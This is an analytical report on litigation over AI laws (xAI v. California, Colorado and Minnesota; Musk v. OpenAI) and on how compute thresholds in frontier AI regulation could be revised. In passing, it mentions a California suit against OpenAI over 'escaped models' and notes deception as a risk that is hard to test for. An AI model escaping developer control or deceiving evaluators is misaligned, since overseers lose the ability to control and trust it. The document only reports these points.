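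It is also unclear whether a developer must describe the training data of a model that it licenses from another company and builds into its own system. Judge Bernal did not decide this question because xAI had not claimed to have such a system.

The free speech claim came closer to succeeding. Bernal thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning it, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare products, and so applied intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, California must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary.

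xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. According to Popular AI, the court had not published a decision by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and the proceedings before Bernal are on hold.

The appeal may settle how closely a definition in a frontier AI law has to fit the danger. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that xAI wants the judges to apply strict scrutiny, while California wants a much more lenient test. Under the lenient test, a rough proxy for danger such as training compute is good enough. Under strict scrutiny, a state needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law. A company could argue that the law is not narrowly tailored because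 the proxy covers some safe models and misses some dangerous ones.

Exemptions can also give challengers an argument against a law. AB 2013 exempts certain models for security, aviation or national defence, and xAI argues that this discriminates by viewpoint because it treats data for a military model as more deserving of secrecy than data for creative writing. The argument seems weak, since a model's purpose is not a viewpoint. It would be weaker against SB 53's compute threshold, which does not depend on what a model is for.

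Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that the courts would probably side with the state. But Rashkovich warned that repeated requests for injunctions could lead to such laws being blocked and reinstated unpredictably.

### Definitions under attack in Colorado

The clearest challenge to a statutory definition of AI came in xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. The state's 2024 law required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It defined a high-risk system as one that, "when deployed, makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). Consequential decisions included those about jobs, loans, housing and health care.

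xAI sued in April 2026, with free speech again its main argument. But it also claimed that the law failed to "adequately define" the terms "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination", as quoted in *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*, from Mealey's. This was a challenge to the definitions as well as to the duties.

xAI undermined its own argument, though. To sue, it had to show that the law affected it, so it told the court that Grok, its chatbot, was a high-risk system. PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026) lists the examples in the complaint, which include recruiters who use Grok to summarise résumés and mortgage brokers who use it to check documents. A company that can explain in such detail why a definition covers its product will struggle to persuade a judge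 that nobody can understand it.

The stronger complaint is that the definition was too broad. A "substantial factor" included any use of AI to generate content that someone then used as a basis for an important decision. Grok could therefore become high-risk because of what a customer did with it, and xAI might not know. Compute thresholds avoid this problem because they depend on the developer's own actions.

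The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law on 24 April, its first intervention in a challenge to state AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). In January, the department had set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility", according to the department's memo, is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the Task Force, so it is not certain that the Task Force ran the Colorado case.

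The department also challenged Colorado's definition of "algorithmic discrimination," though not its definition of AI. Colorado excluded from the term any use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains that the government considered this exclusion unconstitutional because it allowed different treatment by race or sex without the justification the Constitution requires.

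No judge ruled on any of this. Colorado agreed not to enforce the law for the time being, and a magistrate judge approved the arrangement on 27 April (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the attorney general finishes the necessary rules in time (Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026)). xAI could still revive the dispute, because the court's order gives it 28 days after those rules are final to seek an injunction (Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026)).

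The episode suggests that a lawsuit can lead to a change in a definition without a judgment. xAI's suit gave Colorado's legislators a deadline for revising the law, but they had already wanted to revise it for two years, so the suit was not the only cause.

### Minnesota's narrower law

xAI's third suit concerns a Minnesota law against "nudification" tools, which generate realistic intimate images of real people. The law defines the technology by a single output, and xAI argues that it covers too much protected speech. This is a dispute about scope, but nobody has to decide whether a model is general or advanced. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports that the Justice Department supported the company here too.

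The trial judge refused an injunction on 4 September, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law before suing. xAI appealed the same day, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The law's status is unclear. In October, gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reported that the company had blocked it, which seems inconsistent with the September ruling unless a higher court had intervened.

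### The frontier laws

As of early December 2026, nobody, including the Justice Department, appears to have sued to overturn SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. xAI, the most litigious developer, published a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, presumably to prepare to comply.

These laws are harder to challenge than Colorado's. The law firm Akerman points out that the Illinois law does not prescribe what developers' models should say. A challenge would more likely focus on interstate commerce or on the duty to publish safety frameworks, where it could use whatever the Ninth Circuit decides about AB 2013. The interstate commerce argument could involve the definitions, because SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention California, whereas Colorado's old law applied to developers "doing business in this state".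 A court could avoid the constitutional question by presuming, as California's courts usually do, that the legislature did not mean to regulate conduct entirely outside the state.

The definitions could also reach a judge through enforcement. If California's suit against OpenAI over its escaped models comes to depend on SB 53, the company could dispute that those models were frontier models. A court would then have to rule for the first time on how to count training operations toward the law's 10^26 threshold. But OpenAI has so far accepted the statutory category.

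States can also avoid the definitions. On 14 October, eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. They used laws against unfair and deceptive business practices (Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*), which apply to chatbots as they do to other consumer products. As long as such general laws are available, a state has little reason to risk a case that depends on the meaning of "foundation model".

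The federal government's own category of frontier models has come before a court only indirectly. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* describes a nonprofit ethics watchdog's suit for records about how the administration reviews these models. The court will have to decide whether officials must release the records, which it can do without deciding which models the review should cover.

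### AGI in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's dispute with OpenAI is the closest an American court has come to defining AGI. Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued in a California state court in February 2024, arguing that GPT-4 was already AGI. Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI, so he asked the court to declare that it did not cover GPT-4.

As evidence that GPT-4 was AGI, Musk's complaint cited a 2023 paper in which Microsoft's own researchers wrote that the model could reasonably be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. The words "yet still incomplete" weakened that evidence. The complaint also used OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". GPT-4 plainly did not meet that test in 2024.

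Musk withdrew his suit against OpenAI in June 2024, before any ruling. Even if the case had continued, a judge might have avoided the scientific question of whether GPT-4 was artificial general intelligence. The contract left that decision to OpenAI's board, so the court could have asked whether the board had acted in good faith instead.

Musk sued again in federal court that August. The new complaint again raised Microsoft's licence, but the claims tried in spring 2026 were about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose and enriched themselves. AGI came up constantly in the evidence because the founders had set out to build it and share its benefits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell testified for Musk as an expert on the dangers of AI and of a race towards AGI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept most of the argument about human extinction away from the jury.

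No witness had to establish that a particular model was AGI, because the claims did not depend on it. In May the jury decided the case by finding that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal. The parties had argued for more than two years about a company founded to build AGI without any court needing to define the term.

### What courts call AI in their own rules

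Judges have also written definitions, mostly because lawyers began filing briefs that cited cases invented by chatbots. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in northern Texas required lawyers to certify how they had used generative AI. He defined the term only by listing ChatGPT, Harvey.AI and Google Bard, which Google renamed within a year. Judge Michael Baylson, in Pennsylvania, ordered lawyers to disclose any use of "artificial intelligence" but did not define it, so it may have been unclear whether the order covered the search function in a legal database.

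The northern Texas court later adopted a general rule with a proper definition, which covers a computer tool that can generate new content in response to a prompt by "learning from a large reference database of examples". This definition does not draw on the one in the U.S. Code, which refers to human-defined objectives. It suits the court's purpose better because the court is concerned with tools that write text. A compute threshold would not help, since a small model can invent a case as easily as a large one.

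Courts also describe AI when they explain the facts of a dispute. A 2024 ruling in the government's competition case against Google calls AI "the science and engineering of getting machines … to exhibit intelligent behavior". In its motion against AB 2013, xAI quotes this description and cites the U.S. Code's definition beside it as though the two were interchangeable. The ruling describes a field of research and the Code describes a kind of system, but neither case depended on the difference.

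The federal judiciary has tried to avoid the term "AI" in its rules of evidence. A proposed Rule 707, published for comment in August 2025, would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to "machine-generated evidence" when no expert presents it. The rule would exempt "simple scientific instruments", so a judge might have to decide how simple a device must be to qualify, but not whether it is AI.

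## How thresholds are revised as models change

The European Commission is responsible for updating the European Union's compute threshold, and the state legislature is responsible for updating California's. Courts can only interpret a threshold or strike it down. As of early December 2026, neither the Commission nor the legislature appears to have changed its threshold, although the largest models have grown a great deal since both were chosen.

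### Two kinds of drift

A fixed threshold covers more models each year because developers keep using more compute. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) assumes in its main scenario that the largest training runs will keep growing 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European threshold of 10^25 operations and the Californian one of 10^26 equals about 18 months of growth.

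Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that OpenAI's small o3-mini matched its full-size o1 in mathematics and programming only a few months after o1 came out. Epoch AI thinks o1 probably took more than 10^25 operations to train and o3-mini fewer. If so, the AI Act presumes systemic risk for o1 but not for o3-mini, even though the two are equally good at mathematics.

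A single threshold cannot both exempt models that are no longer advanced and cover small models that have become capable, because the first requires raising the threshold and the second requires lowering it.

Caputo (2025) argues that while developers improved their models mainly by scaling up pre-training, regulators could see which companies were buying the necessary resources and roughly predict what a training run would produce. Caputo sees growing evidence that this period is ending, with serious consequences for rules that assume it will last. The EU and California have since dealt with part of the problem by counting the compute used for reinforcement learning as well as pre-training. Neither counts the compute a deployed model uses to answer its users, so a shift towards longer reasoning still weakens the link between the compute total and what a model can do.

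### How many models are above each threshold

Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10^25 operations, but the list ends in mid-2025. Only two have estimates above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. Eight of the 33 have no estimate and are included because of their performance and their developers' resources. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch AI could not rule them out confidently.

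| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, Epoch AI's list | 33 | 2 |
| Start of 2027, Epoch AI's projection | Not given here | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028, a separate forecast from 2025 | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| 2030, Epoch AI's projection | Not given here | 235 (61 to 528) |

The forecasts agree fairly well, but the separate forecast relies mainly on Epoch AI's data, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks. The ranges in Epoch AI's projections come from different assumptions about investment in the largest training run, the number of notable models released each year, and how many of them come close to the largest run. In the low scenario, spending on the largest computing cluster levels off at $30 billion. In the high scenario, it reaches about $1 trillion by 2030. Even the low scenario would put 61 models above California's threshold, which legislators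 described in 2025 as capturing the current frontier.

These projections include only "notable" models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, so they understate how many models exceed lower thresholds. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably trained with more than 10^23 operations, the figure in the Commission's Guidelines, and counted only 156 of them as notable.

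### What the European Commission can change

Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". A delegated act is a binding rule that the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law. The Commission largely decides when a change is necessary, even though Article 51(3) is worded as a duty.

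The article gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because a given ability then takes less compute, while better hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford a large training run. The Commission may also add benchmarks and indicators, so it could introduce a test of capability. It is less clear that a power to "amend" thresholds would let it replace the number with a formula.

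The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act, mainly postponed duties for high-risk AI systems. The Act will now take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline. The regulation did not change Articles 51 to 55, the designation criteria in Annex XIII or the definitions of general-purpose models, so the 10^25 compute threshold remains in place.

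Amendments to Article 97 of the EU AI Act, which governs delegated acts, mostly add new powers on other subjects. The text restates the conditions for changing the threshold. The Commission's power to do so runs for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, opposes the renewal. Either institution can revoke the power at any time. A new threshold takes effect only if neither institution objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

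If the Commission adopted a new threshold on 15 January 2027, it would normally take effect in mid-April, or in mid-July if the European Parliament or the Council extended the objection period. It could take effect sooner if both said early that they would not object. Drafting and consultation come before adoption and have no fixed length. The largest training runs would roughly double during a six-month objection period if they kept growing at the rate Epoch AI assumes.

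The Commission has considered using the power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. No delegated act seems to have followed.

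Part of the difficulty may be that no higher threshold works well. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list that have a compute estimate, 23 are below 10^26, so adopting California's figure would remove the presumption of systemic risk from nearly all of them. A smaller increase would sort models oddly. A threshold of 4 × 10^25 would still cover Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Google announced in 2023 (estimated at 5.0 × 10^25), but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 2025 (estimated at 3.4 × 10^25). The Commission could still designate a capable model that fell below the new threshold, but it would have to justify each designation.

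### California's yearly review

The California Department of Technology must give the legislature recommendations on the definitions in SB 53 by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether the definitions still identify models and developers at the frontier, but only a new statute can change them.

California's laws normally take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them. A change recommended in January 2027 would ordinarily take effect at the start of 2028, when the largest runs would be 4.6 times bigger on the same assumption. The legislature can make a law effective immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote. It can also move quickly. Senator Wiener added the frontier provisions to SB 53 in July 2025, and they were in force less than six months later.

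An outdated threshold does less damage in California than in Europe. As more models cross 10^26 operations, more developers in California will have to publish short reports and disclose incidents, but the revenue test limits the heavier duties to a few large companies. In Europe, every provider above the threshold must meet all the systemic-risk duties unless the Commission accepts its objections.

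Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that states with similar triggers might count compute differently, so a model could be covered in one state but not in another. The same would happen if California updated its threshold and New York and Illinois did not.

### A threshold tied to the largest runs

Legislators could write a threshold that adjusts automatically. For example, a law could cover every model trained with at least 10% of the compute of the largest training run known on 1 January each year. The main advantage is that the number of covered models would stay manageable. In its main scenario, Epoch AI expects only 11 notable models in 2030 to be trained with at least 10% of the largest run's compute.

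The table shows such a rule applied over two years. It starts with a largest training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, about what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, and uses the same growth rate of 4.6 times a year. It also assumes, for illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year.

| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
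| Largest training run | 5.0 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^28 |
| Relative threshold (10%) | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| Does the relative rule cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26? | Yes | No | No |
| Does California's rule cover it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compute needed to match a model at the starting threshold | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^24 |

A 2 × 10^26 FLOP model may be four times the threshold when a developer plans it, but just below the threshold if training finishes a year later, because the threshold has risen. The developer cannot know this in advance, since the new threshold depends on what its competitors do. Lawmakers could fix the problem by applying the threshold in force on the day training starts. Identical runs started on 31 December and 1 January might then have different duties, but this is common in laws with a start date.

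The problem in the last row is harder to fix. After two years, a developer can match a model that was at the starting threshold with 5.6 × 10^24 operations, about 1/190 of the new threshold. If the original model was dangerous, a new one with the same abilities is probably still dangerous, and far more people can now afford to make one. California's fixed threshold is also too high to cover the new model, but only by a factor of 18. A relative threshold suits a law meant to give officials an early look at the newest models, but it is a poor choice for a law against a particular danger unless defences improve as quickly as the models do.

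Such a rule would also give one company a lot of influence over other companies' duties. If it trained a model with 1.1 × 10^28 operations while its nearest rival stopped at 10^27, the rival would fall outside the law. Regulators can also only compare models with the training runs they know about.

### Capability tests and combinations

A capability test would treat o1 and o3-mini alike if they were equally capable, whereas a threshold based on the number of training operations might not. To design such a test, regulators could start from existing scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index.

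Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if finding a dangerous ability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to look for one. They add that such abilities may emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. They also think a frontier law exists largely to find out which properties are dangerous, so it makes little sense to require an answer before the law applies. This is persuasive for poorly understood risks such as deception, but less so for cyberattacks, where evaluators already have fairly mature tests.

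A regulator could weaken developers' incentive not to test their models by requiring tests, but it would then need a rule for which models to test. That rule could use training compute, which is close to the "initial filter" that Bommasani and colleagues suggested. Suppose every general-purpose model trained with more than 10^24 operations had to be tested, and only those that came near the best models had the heavier duties. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10^24, would have been tested on its release and might well have had those duties. Llama 3.1 405B would have had them in 2024 but would have since lost them.

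This combination is probably the most accurate of the alternatives, but the regulator would have to maintain two thresholds, one of them based on benchmarks that become too easy within a few years. Many small developers would have to run tests only to learn that they have no further duties, and the law would still not cover any capable model below the compute threshold.

### Regulating companies instead of models

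Ball and Ramakrishnan would stop using models to determine which developers the law covers. In their sample text, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A covered company would have duties for its activities as a whole, including how it protects its secrets and checks its staff.

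Their best argument is that frontier companies change more slowly than the models they build, and that legislators without a technical background can follow changes in spending more easily than changes in training methods. They compare AI with finance, where American law often regulates the institution because its products change quickly. Drug regulation starts from the product instead, since a drug takes years to develop and does not normally become riskier after it leaves the factory.

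A company-wide rule would also cover risks that come from several models together rather than from one model crossing a threshold. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a powerful autonomous model with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. Together they could pose a serious risk, but a law that covered only large models would miss the weaker one. A system of hundreds of small models working in parallel could also pose a serious risk, and such a law would miss it entirely.

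The sample text would fully cover a laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on research and earned nothing, whereas SB 53's revenue test would leave it with only the lighter duties.

The main weakness of the $1 billion test is that it would miss a developer that builds a dangerous model cheaply, which becomes more likely each year as training costs fall. The threshold would also become outdated. In Epoch AI's main scenario, the cost of hardware for the largest training run triples each year and reaches $200 billion by 2030, when $1 billion would no longer identify the leading developers. Hardware cost would still grow more slowly than compute, which grows 4.6-fold a year.

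The proposal also uses vague definitions. Among other requirements, the spending has to be on models with reasoning abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so a company could dispute how much of its research budget counts. But the dispute would be about accounts, which outsiders can audit more easily than training logs.

### Certainty and accuracy

Developers have good reasons to want a fixed numerical threshold. They decide on a large training run months in advance, and in Europe they may have to notify the Commission before it starts. Both are difficult if the threshold depends on rivals' models or on later test results.

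A fixed compute threshold still leaves uncertainty for developers close to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count compute twice when a run fails and restarts, what happens when a model keeps learning after its release, and how to treat a small model whose design a covered model discovered. The Commission's Guidelines, published the same month, settled some questions of this kind, such as whether failed experiments count, but California has left most of them open. Developers can avoid the uncertainty by staying far from the threshold.

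Lowering a threshold while a developer is training a model may impose duties that the developer did not plan for. Raising it does the developer no harm, because the developer ends up with fewer duties than it expected. Lawmakers could therefore apply increases immediately, but decreases only to training that starts after a notice period.

Updating the threshold on a known date each year would give developers most of the certainty of a fixed threshold. The European Commission could do this with the power it already has, though the objection period would take up three to six months of each year. California's legislature would have to pass a new bill each time or give an agency the kind of power it removed from SB 53. A threshold updated yearly would still be somewhat out of date by the end of its year, when the largest training runs might be 4.6 times bigger. The current European threshold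 dates from December 2023, and three years of growth at that rate would make the largest runs almost a hundred times bigger.
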